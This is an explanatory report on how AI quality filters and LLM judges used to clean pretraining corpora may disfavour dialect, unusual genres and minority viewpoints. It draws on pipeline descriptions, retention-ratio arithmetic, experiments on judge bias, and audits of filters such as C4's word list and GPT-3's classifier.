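# Conventionality bias in AI-filtered training text and its effect on epistemic diversity

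## What does it mean for an AI judge to filter or tag training text?

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from web pages, and the raw web contains far more advertising, error messages and copied boilerplate than developers want a model to learn from. Developers therefore clean the text before training, and one of their tools is an AI judge, a trained model that scores or labels each document. The judge may be a small program that weighs word counts or a large language model that follows written instructions. A quality filter keeps the documents that score above a threshold and discards the rest. Tagging attaches the score or label to a document without removing it, so developers can decide later how much to use it.

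An AI judge has a conventionality bias if it marks a text down for departing from common forms or opinions, even though the text is as accurate and useful as others that score higher. The term is a working label, since the several literatures that address this question have no common name for it. Relevant evidence comes from studies of dialect in language technology, audits of web corpora, experiments that use language models as graders, and research on how varied models' answers are. The worry is that developers may remove some text that is unpopular but right, and a model can learn little from text that was removed.

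### From web crawl to corpus

Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has the most fully documented recent data pipeline. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described each stage in *Olmo 3* and released the resulting data. They started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, collected up to the end of 2024.

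First, a program tries to extract the readable text from a web page by removing code and menus. The choice of program already affects which text survives. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building web corpora, describes a trade-off between how much text an extractor retains, how clean the result is, and how much computing it requires.

Developers then select pages in the language they want using a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each category a probability. Here the classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and developers choose a cut-off. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4, an early English web corpus, required a probability of 0.99, while the later RefinedWeb and Dolma corpora required 0.65 and 0.5. Even the cut-off of 0.5 removed 61.7% of Dolma's web pages. A strict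 cut-off keeps out text in other languages, but Albalak and colleagues warn that it can also discard dialects such as African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. The filter can therefore remove a page for its dialect before anyone assesses its quality.

Rule-based cleaning involves no learning. Typical rules drop documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, documents full of symbols, and documents that repeat the same lines. Such rules take little compute but are rather imprecise. Albalak and colleagues note that lists of forbidden words can throw out legal and medical pages, and a rule against lines of uniform length, which works well on computer code, would delete a good deal of poetry. The Olmo 3 team applied most of its rules before the language check, while other developers check the language first.

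The Olmo 3 team deduplicated its data by deleting exact duplicates, then near-duplicates, then long passages that recur across pages. This stage probably helps rare text, since it reduces a page copied on thousands of sites to one document and leaves unique pages alone. The effect may not last, though, because the team deduplicated aggressively so that it could later repeat the documents that scored well.

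After filtering with rules, developers score the remaining text with a model, because rules miss text that is well formed but nearly empty of content. They usually choose a reference corpus, a set of documents that represents good text, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. Wikipedia and books are traditional choices. Olmo 3's developers used plain-language answers from a question forum and several collections of exchanges with chatbots. Other developers use a large language model as the judge and ask it to rate documents directly, which costs much more per page.

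Another kind of score uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* words to which the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each given the words before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ).

If the model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. Familiar text has low perplexity, and a filter of this type discards text whose perplexity is too high. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a corpus of openly licensed text, describes a similar but simpler filter that removes documents whose words are extremely improbable based on frequency alone, to catch pages that a scanner has garbled. The same project also ran a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold, to remove only noise. A quality filter can remove very little text or a great deal, depending on where the developer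 sets the threshold.

Developers can use the same score to tag, remove or reweight text. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gives 480 labelled bins. At this stage, the scores only tag the pages. The team then ran experiments with many small models to estimate how much of each topic to include, and the best mixture raised the share of science and software well above its natural level. Within each topic, a curve set how often pages from each tier would appear. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

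| Stage in Olmo 3 (web pages only) | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl after text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one page in 80 reached the model. Most of the others were removed before the quality classifier ran, many because they were duplicates or not in English. An audit of the classifier alone therefore covers a late and fairly small part of the selection.

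### Four ways to be unconventional

"High-quality" has no agreed definition for pretraining text. Albalak and colleagues follow common usage, in which it means text that people wrote and that probably went through some editing. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, add that developers can build their own values into a model by how they define a quality filter. Whether a definition disfavours unconventional text depends partly on what "unconventional" means, and four meanings are easy to confuse.

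A text may be unusual in form, which covers dialect, spelling and style. A recipe in AAL can give the same instructions as one in standard English. A text may also be unusual in where its author comes from. A school newspaper in a poor rural district may report ordinary events in standard English, but it comes from a place that contributes little to encyclopedias or the national press. Other texts are unusual in subject or genre, such as fan fiction, poems and repair notes for obsolete radios. Finally, a text may make unusual claims. Some of these are dissent on questions where reasonable people differ. Others are fringe claims that are correct, as when a patients' group describes a drug's side effect before any regulator has recognised it.

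Evidence about one of these four does not establish another. A classifier that works from word frequencies can detect dialect spellings directly, but "the treatment works" and "the treatment does not work" contain almost the same words. Such a filter might remove a dialect and leave dissent untouched. A large language model instructed to reward accuracy could do the opposite, giving slang no penalty but marking down a true statement that most of its training text contradicts. The four may also occur together. If dissenters write mainly on blogs and forums, in an informal style, then a filter that reacts only to style will remove their claims as a side effect. Finding out whether this happens requires a study of claims rather than dialect.

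### The arithmetic of retention

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000,000 documents, of which 50,000 (5%) are in a minority dialect. A filter keeps 4% of the dialect documents and 10% of the rest. That leaves 2,000 dialect documents and 95,000 others, so the dialect's share falls from 5% to about 2.1% (2,000 of 97,000).

The retention ratio expresses this in one number. It is the share of a group's documents that a filter keeps, divided by the share it keeps of all other documents: here 4% / 10% = 0.4. A ratio of 1 leaves the group's share unchanged. In general, if a group starts with share *s* and the filter has retention ratio *r*, the new share is

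*s*′ = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*).

Filtering reduced dialect pages from one for every 19 other pages to one for every 47.5, which is exactly 0.4 times the original odds.

When several filters run in sequence and act independently, their retention ratios multiply. Three filters with a ratio of 0.8 each, none of them alarming alone, have a combined ratio of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which reduces the dialect's share from 5% to about 2.6%.

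"Independently" is a strong condition because it requires that, within each group, a page that has passed one filter has the same chance of passing the next as any other page. For example, two filters might each keep half of the dialect pages and 80% of the rest, a ratio of 0.625. If they act independently, 25% of the dialect pages and 64% of the others survive both, and the combined ratio is about 0.39. If both reject exactly the same pages, the second filter changes nothing and the ratio stays at 0.625. If they tend to reject different dialect pages, the ratio can fall below 0.39.

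Real filters overlap. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web-scale corpora, describes a pipeline with two language checks followed by a quality scorer that works as a third, because it also marks down off-language text. If a researcher measures each filter's ratio only on the pages that reach it, multiplying those ratios gives the exact overall ratio, however much the filters overlap.

The same calculation applies to reweighting. If each dialect page appears once in the training mix while other pages appear twice on average, the effective ratio is 0.5. Nobody has removed a document, so an audit that counts only deletions would miss the difference.

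### When unequal removal is bias

A ratio of 0.4 shows that the filter removed dialect pages and other pages at different rates, but the judge may have been reacting to differences in spam, length or topic rather than to the dialect.

A filter with no bias against dialect can produce the same figures. Suppose a filter considers only length, keeping 2% of short pages and 18% of long ones. If half of the ordinary pages are long, it keeps 10% of the ordinary pages. If only one in eight dialect pages is long, perhaps because most are forum comments, it keeps 4% of the dialect pages, and the retention ratio is again 0.4.

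To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare pages that match in length, topic and usefulness, or write the same content in two dialects and score both versions. Both methods require someone to judge which differences are legitimate grounds for removal. A preference for long articles over short posts, for example, may itself be a convention with little to do with accuracy. Researchers can also miss a bias when the retention ratio is 1, because a group's pages may be better than average but kept only at the average rate.

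The dialect makes up 2.1% of the documents whether the cause is a biased judge or a length rule, so the effect on a model trained on them is the same. The cause matters for the remedy, because a better judge would help only if the judge's bias is the cause.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can run such tests only on pipelines they can see, and the leading developers disclose very little about theirs. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, with enforcement from August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists the stated aims as transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Those aims don't call for a detailed account of quality scoring, and the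 companies have not volunteered one.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text and includes Common Crawl among the sources. For its public datasets it lists "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering", but gives no criteria or removal rates. It mentions model-based classifiers only as a possible means of excluding illegal material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, likewise mentions scoring and filtering only in connection with illegal content. Both companies marked the optional field for other information about data processing as not applicable. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists "deduplication and classification" among the cleaning methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but doesn't give the classification criteria. Google's *Gemini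 3 Pro Model Card* also mentions quality filtering but gives no details.

Independent assessments support this. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the published summaries mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions and found that the average fell from 58 to about 41 in a year. Part of the fall may reflect stricter questions, since 55 of the 100 were new. Stricter questions less easily explain the low scores on training inputs. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosures about data, computing power and other inputs, three of which were for data processing, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three at most. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage openness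 about data, but they see the wide spread between companies as a sign that secrecy is largely a choice.

Audits of filtering therefore rely on open corpora and on filters that researchers can download or rebuild. Their findings may carry over to closed pipelines, because *FLUX* describes the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. But pipelines with the same design can still select different pages if their reference corpora or cut-offs differ, and the developers of the most widely used models keep both secret.

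## Why would an AI judge prefer conventional text?

Developers can't directly measure accuracy or usefulness across billions of pages, so they use substitutes, such as a page's resemblance to text they already trust or another model's rating. These substitutes tend to favour familiar text, in ways that depend on the kind of judge. As a result, a filter can mark down dialect and dissent even if its developer has nothing against either.

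### Comparing a page with a reference corpus

*The Pile* (2021), an early open corpus, used the basic method, which came from OpenAI's GPT-3. It trained a fastText classifier to distinguish web pages that Reddit users had linked to from ordinary Common Crawl pages. fastText is a small program that works from the words on a page and, in this case, pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier kept about 24% of the pages. Its training labels recorded only where each page came from, and nobody had rated any page for quality.

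A short calculation gives the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would learn. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference corpus, and p_web(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. If a fraction π of the training documents come from the reference corpus, then by Bayes' rule the probability that x came from there is

η(x) = π p_ref(x) / [π p_ref(x) + (1 − π) p_web(x)].

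During training, the classifier gives each document a probability *q* of belonging to the reference corpus. The penalty is −ln *q* if the document does belong there and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. For document x the average penalty is −η ln *q* − (1 − η) ln(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = η. The ideal classifier therefore outputs η(x), and the logarithm of its odds is

ln [η(x) / (1 − η(x))] = ln [p_ref(x) / p_web(x)] + ln [π / (1 − π)].

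The last term is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It is zero when there are equal numbers of reference and web documents.

Under this formula, accuracy and usefulness raise a page's score only to the extent that accurate and useful text is more common in the reference corpus than on the web. It often is, which is why the method works, but any other feature that is more common there, including a house style, raises the score in the same way.

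Naive Bayes, a simplified classifier, makes the effect of a single word easy to calculate. It treats the words in a document as independent of one another, so the score becomes a sum over the words *w*:

score(x) = constant + Σ ln [p_ref(*w*) / p_web(*w*)].

Take *finna*, an AAL word meaning "about to", and suppose it is 20 times rarer in the reference corpus than on the web. Each occurrence then adds ln(1/20), or about −3, to the log-odds. If the rest of the page has log-odds of +2, the score changes like this:

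| Occurrences of *finna* | Log-odds | Probability of "reference" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 3 | −7 | 0.1% |

A word twice as common in the reference corpus as on the web adds only 0.69, so it takes more than four such words to make up for one *finna*.

Naive Bayes exaggerates the effect because dialect words tend to occur together. After a page has used *finna*, a second dialect word is hardly surprising, but Naive Bayes still counts it in full. FastText averages over the words on a page instead of adding them up, so one dialect word in a long article has little effect, though a page written entirely in dialect can still score low.

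A word lowers a page's score only if it is rarer in the reference corpus than on the web, not merely because it is rare. The part number of an obsolete radio may occur once in a billion words in both, in which case the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The score therefore depends heavily on which documents the developer chose as good examples.

### Choosing the good examples

A filter built on the traditional choices, Wikipedia and books, favours encyclopedic prose. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training corpora usually called DCLM, introduced a different reference set, and Olmo 3's developers later chose a similar one. The DCLM team trained fastText on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half positive examples. The positive examples came in roughly equal parts from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written by language models,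 and from the highest-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter keeps the 10% of pages it scores highest.

The team chose this set because models trained on the resulting corpus scored 41.0 on a core group of benchmarks, against 37.5 for the best of the more traditional reference sets. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the positive examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text. By the formula above, a page scores well if it is more probable as a chatbot's answer or a popular forum explanation than as a web page. About half of the positive examples are model output, so a page scores better if it resembles model output.

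The effect shows up in exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports that the DCLM classifier ranked every sample from two tests, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), in its top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of pages would make these questions about 20 times as common in the corpus. Exam questions are usually clean and clear, so some would deserve a high rank under any filter, but the fact that all of them reached the top 5% suggests that the classifier also responds to their format.

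Other formats may score low for the same reason. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the DCLM classifier and examined pages with surprising scores. It suggests the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form, as low quality. The evidence is a handful of cases and the paper promotes a rival method, so this is a plausible interpretation more than a finding. If it is correct, a professionally edited news report is unconventional by this filter's standard. "Conventional" here describes whatever the reference set has more of, which need not be formal or prestigious.

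Some developers use a classifier's own decisions to train its next version. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents small models for phones and similar devices, describes a classifier whose first positive examples included textbook-style passages written by a language model. The pages it accepted and rejected then became training data for the next version. An unusual page that the first version wrongly rejects can therefore become an example of bad text for the second. The paper reports that repeating this process made the classifier more precise and stable, which could also happen if it were making the same mistakes more consistently.

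### Ranking by perplexity

A perplexity filter leaves out the comparison with the web. If its language model has learned from a reference corpus, the filter ranks documents by

ln perplexity(x) = −(1/*N*) ln p_ref(x),

where *N* is the number of words. Since there is no p_web(x) to divide by, the radio's part number now counts against its page, just as a dialect word does. Anything the model has seldom seen raises the perplexity, whatever the reason it is rare.

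*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case, the older corpus CC-100, which includes only text with low perplexity under a simple statistical model of Wikipedia. The DCLM team tested perplexity filtering with a somewhat larger model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Both filters rank a page by how easily a reader of such sources could guess each next word.

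Because perplexity is an average, a few odd words have a limited effect on it. If a 100-word page has a perplexity of 50 and five of its words are replaced with words to which the model assigns one-twentieth of the probability, the logarithm of the perplexity rises by about 5 × ln(20) / 100 = 0.15, and the perplexity rises to about 58. With 20 replacements it reaches about 91. The true increase is probably larger, since an unexpected word can also make the words after it harder to predict.

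The perplexity gap can be wide for African American Language (AAL). Penedo and colleagues trained a model on FineWeb, their general web corpus, and measured a perplexity of 247 on tweets associated with African American speakers and 99 on tweets associated with white speakers. They weren't testing a filter, and the two sets of tweets may also differ in topic and spelling. But a developer who used that model to filter out all text above a single perplexity cut-off would have removed far more of the tweets associated with African American speakers.

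### Copying a large model's ratings

Rating a whole crawl with a large language model is too expensive, so a developer can have the model rate a sample of pages against a written description of good text, then train a small classifier to predict the ratings.

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu this way. They had Meta's chat model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a simple regression on 410,000 of the ratings, using an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers, and kept the other 50,000 for testing. Then they ran this small classifier over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.

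The prompt describes five points, which a page collects one at a time:

- The first is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- The second is for material that bears on education but is superficial, mixed with other content, or disorganised and incoherent in style.
- The third is for a coherent page that introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula", perhaps like the opening of a textbook.
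- The fourth is for a page like a textbook chapter, with a "clear and consistent writing style" and little irrelevant material.
- The fifth is for a page perfectly suited to primary or grade school, easy to follow and free of complex content.

The model also had to justify its total in up to 100 words. Penedo and colleagues asked for school-level material to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so they evidently expected it to have biases of its own.

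None of the five points mentions factual accuracy. A page scores higher if it is organised, coherent and close to a curriculum, and curricula mostly contain settled knowledge. A page from a patients' group describing a side effect before regulators recognise it would struggle to earn the third point, even if it was right. This isn't a flaw in an educational corpus, but it becomes a convention when developers use the score to measure quality in general.

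The third point matters most because FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score 3 or higher. That leaves about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on another web corpus, reports that a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36%. The higher threshold therefore removes about 4 trillion more tokens, many of them presumably from pages with sound information but loose presentation. The stricter version is still in use, for example in the training data of *EngGPT2* (2026), an open language model.

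An AI judge's preferences also depend on its prompt. For its own classifier, *Gaperon* asked a model to consider accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. The accuracy criterion should help a correct but unpopular page if the model can recognise that it is correct. A page written in African American Language could score lower because of the grammar criterion, since the language's grammatical rules differ from those of standard English.

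The small classifier can also make errors when it copies Llama's ratings. At the threshold of 3, Penedo and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. This score combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had rated at least 3 with the share of pages rated at least 3 that the classifier accepted. The test can't detect a bias in Llama's ratings, because a classifier that copied those ratings perfectly, including the bias, would score higher.

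*MoganBert-TR* (2026), about a Turkish language model, describes a longer chain. A large model rated about 6,000 documents. FastText reached only 54% accuracy in learning these ratings, and an earlier fastText version had discarded legitimate short texts along with the rubbish. A medium-sized model got 71% of the ratings exactly right and 94% within one point, but it was too slow for a whole crawl. The team therefore used about 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions to train a new fastText classifier, which agreed with it 94.4% of the time and ran about 90 times faster. This agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining 5.6% fell evenly on all kinds of writing. Nor does it show whether the fast classifier, which uses little information beyond words, had learned to recognise good pages by their vocabulary.

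### Experiments on large models as judges

No simple formula describes how a large model rates text, so researchers have to test its preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tests whether models favour familiar text more than people do. The study used 33,000 conversations in which a person asked two chatbots a question and picked the better answer. Eight language models then judged the same pairs of answers, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

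The first experiment tested whether eight models favored their own answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 chose it too 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other chatbot's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. The paper uses the difference between these rates, 0.52, as its measure of self-preference, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4's value was the highest of the eight. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also showed a clear bias, while three other models slightly undervalued their own answers.

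Wataoka and colleagues suspected that familiarity was the cause, since a model's own answers have low perplexity for that model. For the six judges whose perplexities they could calculate, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared each judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. So did all the models they tested from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges treated their own answers much like other models' answers.

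The comparison with people makes this the most direct evidence that large models give extra credit for familiarity. If low-perplexity answers were simply better, people should have favoured them just as much. The paper presents the result as curves rather than one number, so the size of the effect is hard to state. The perplexity test also leaves out GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference, because OpenAI does not release the necessary probabilities. In one example, people preferred a plain list of blue objects, but GPT-4 preferred its own list, which opened by saying that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. That looks like a preference for a trained habit, which may or may not be the same as a preference for low perplexity.

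In another experiment, perplexity did not fully explain the judges' preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, exam questions in 15 languages. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer and was told to ignore the language of the answers. When only one answer was in English, most judges favoured English, meaning they were more accurate when the English answer was correct. This bias was stronger when the question was also in English. With questions in other languages, some judges still favoured English, while others favoured the language of the question.

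Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the judges favoured English only because English text has lower perplexity. When they paired English with Chinese, the preference of M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. In a simple linear fit, perplexity would then account for some 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding the answer's language to their statistical model improved the fit, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. The researchers note that their perplexity figures are noisy, which would make language look more important than it is. Even so, correcting a judge's ratings for perplexity probably wouldn't remove all of its bias.

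The same experiment suggests that poor comprehension, independent of taste, could lead a judge to prefer conventional text. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them did little better than chance. A judge that understands a text poorly can't give it credit for its merits. It therefore gives good and bad pages similar ratings, and a filter that keeps only the top tenth may let few of the good ones through. AAL is much closer to standard English than Yoruba is, so any such effect on dialect should be smaller, but Zhou and colleagues did not test dialects.

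Both experiments concern answers to questions, whereas in corpus filtering the judge usually scores a single web page against written criteria, with no question or rival text. The bias may well carry over, since the judges are the same kind of model and their training rewards predicting common text. But this is an inference, and detailed criteria could weaken or strengthen the bias. Both experiments also used older models, and the best current judges may behave differently.

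*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) comes closer to real filtering. GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents, marking each as clean or describing what was wrong with it. The model sometimes labelled mild expletives such as "shut up" as toxic, which the paper attributes to an overly sensitive safety filter. It doesn't report how often this happened. Offensive content made up only 0.7% of all lines in the final labels, so these mistakes would directly remove little text overall, although the losses could be concentrated in informal conversation.

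GPT-4o mini first marked about 54,000 lines as low quality. The researchers then inspected its labels, found that some were mostly applied to good text, and changed those lines back to clean, which left about 45,000. A developer who skipped that inspection would have lost about one in six of the marked lines unnecessarily. The largest remaining low-quality category, at 4% of all lines, covers formatting, style and errors, including grammatical errors. If the model mistakes dialect grammar for bad grammar, the affected lines would end up in this category, but the study doesn't break down its results by dialect.

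### When familiar text is better text

Familiarity is often a sign of quality. Garbled scans, lists of search keywords and bad machine translations all have high perplexity, and few readers would want them. In the DCLM team's comparison, small models trained on text filtered by perplexity scored 29.0 on the core benchmarks, against 27.5 without the filter. Filtering by a large model's ratings of the pages gave 28.6, and filtering with fastText gave 30.2.

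Henriksson and colleagues also found that people mostly agree with the judge. Two annotators checked 726 lines, and their agreement with GPT-4o mini's labels averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators saw the model's label before deciding whether to correct it, which may have raised the figure. The lines that scored highest under the resulting classifier were not very formal, and included a shopper's remark about liking the look of a shirt.

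These results are compatible with a conventionality bias. Suppose that of 100 pages with high perplexity, 90 are garbage and 10 are accurate and useful but written in an unusual way. A filter that discards all 100 improves the average quality of the corpus, and benchmark scores may well rise. No one would notice the loss of the 10 useful pages unless they tested the model on what those pages contained.

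## Do filters remove some groups' writing more than others'?

Audits of open filters mostly find that they remove some groups' writing more than others'. The gaps range from tiny to very large, and the groups that lose more text vary by filter. But most audits don't adjust for topic or length, so they rarely show whether the filter itself is biased.

### A list of forbidden words

The first of these audits to become widely known examined a filter that used a word list, not an AI judge. The developers of C4, an early web corpus in English, deleted every page that contained a term from a list of mostly sexual and obscene words. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported that this filter disproportionately removed text in African American Language (AAL) and text by and about minority groups.

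Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later compared C4 with and without the list. Like Dodge and colleagues, they used a detector, built by other researchers from tweets, that estimates how closely a document's language matches that of different demographic groups. Without the list, C4 had about 395 million documents, of which the detector labelled 447,032 as AAL. With it, C4 had about 365 million, of which 280,604 were labelled as AAL. The list removed about 37% of the AAL documents but only 8% of all documents, a retention ratio of about 0.68.

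It also changed which kinds of AAL remained. The most common AAL feature in the unfiltered version, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "he running"), was far less common in the filtered version. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may affect some speakers more than others, depending on their region or class.

The list did remove many texts that AAL speakers considered unsuitable for a language model to produce. But they also considered about 29% of the remaining AAL texts unsuitable. The list missed some of these because writers get around such lists with asterisks and altered spellings. The ratings are only a rough guide, since the three annotators rarely agreed on what was suitable.

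### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's quality filter that they built from OpenAI's published description. They used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference corpus. The copy classified 91.7% of its test set correctly.

To get texts of one genre from many different places, they then collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers and matched the schools to public data on their students and surroundings. For 968 of the schools, they estimated how each characteristic related to the newspaper's average quality score, holding the others constant. The score is the classifier's probability, from 0% to 100%, that an article is high quality.

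| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 points |
| 10 points more adults with a degree | +0.6 points |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, one school might be in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in an entirely rural county where 20% do. If homes near the first school are worth four times as much, its predicted score is 6.9 + 2.4 + 2.0 = 11.3 points higher. However, all the characteristics together account for only 14% of the differences between schools.

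The individual estimates also depend on which other variables are in the analysis. When Gururangan and colleagues added students' race, home values no longer had a significant effect, and neither did the share of Black students. When they instead added the county's Republican vote share in 2016, home values and rurality were no longer significant. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the analysis can't cleanly separate rurality from Republican vote share. Local education and school size remained significant in both versions.

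None of these versions adjusted for the topic or length of the students' articles, and both strongly affect the filter's scores. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, which is more than the whole gap between entirely rural and entirely urban counties. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. If rural students wrote shorter articles, or wrote more about school events and less about national politics, that could explain much of the gap.

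A filter's preferences would be easier to defend if its scores followed an independent standard of quality. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores with three such standards, starting with accuracy. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' score distributions. The samples were large enough that a substantial difference would have been hard to miss. The filter gave 93% to one article that claimed Germany was starving unvaccinated people.

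The filter also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. Its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate had an average score of 74%, while essays on whether to travel with a tour guide averaged 5%. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning novels and non-fiction, and lower than fan fiction.

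These checks suggest the filter's scores mostly follow topic and genre, though none of the three included the spam and boilerplate the filter is meant to remove.

### Occupations, individuals and organisations

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, applied a similar method to 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to identify its owner's interests, occupation and country, and whether the owner was an individual or an organisation. They then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. Four of the filters were classifiers with different reference corpora, one measured perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia, one applied rules about length and repetition, and four identified English.

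OpenAI sampled pages for GPT-3 according to their scores, while other developers use cut-offs of varying strictness. Lucy and colleagues therefore simulated two extremes for most of the filters, keeping only the top 10% of pages or removing only the bottom 10%.

Filters removed pages from some occupations' websites much more often than others. The copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites when it was set to remove the bottom 10% of all pages. When it kept only the top 10%, it kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites. These differences largely follow the topics each filter's reference corpus covers. For example, a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed quilters' and craft makers' pages unusually often.

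Lucy and colleagues also tested whether the filters favoured high-status work. For the five quality filters that give scores, an occupation's average score correlated with its prestige in a US survey at between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige would account for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in average scores between occupations. The researchers didn't adjust this comparison for topic, so the filters may have favoured the subjects that prestigious jobs involve, such as law and science. Salary correlated significantly with the results of only two filters.

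On the whole, all ten filters favoured individuals over organisations. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because organisations can afford editors and tend to write more formally. When the copy of GPT-3's filter kept the top 10% of pages, it kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. The length and repetition rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

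Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages partly because many organisations' pages are product listings, which most of the filters score poorly. But individuals' pages also scored higher within most topics under eight of the nine filters that give scores. Within a topic, organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer ordinary English words. An informal writer with a personal website is therefore not necessarily at a disadvantage, because a personal blog in fluent prose may look more like a book or a news feature than a company's product page does.

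### Dialect

African American Language (AAL) is very rare in web corpora, and its share varies widely between them. Across 12 corpora, the share of documents that Deas and colleagues' detector labelled as AAL ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered pool. These corpora come from different crawls, so the 200-fold difference isn't the effect of any single filter. The RedPajama-v2 estimate also has a wide margin of error (±0.09 percentage points).

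A better comparison is with FineWeb, the dataset from which Penedo and colleagues selected FineWeb-Edu. The detector labelled about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb as AAL. Dividing the share after filtering by the share before gives 0.0009 / 0.03, or 0.03. For a group this small, that figure is close to the retention ratio, so the educational filter kept labelled documents at roughly a thirtieth of the rate for other documents. This is by far the largest disparity in these audits. But the filter is meant to remove entertainment, and most of the AAL pages in C4 whose source the researchers could classify came from entertainment sites.

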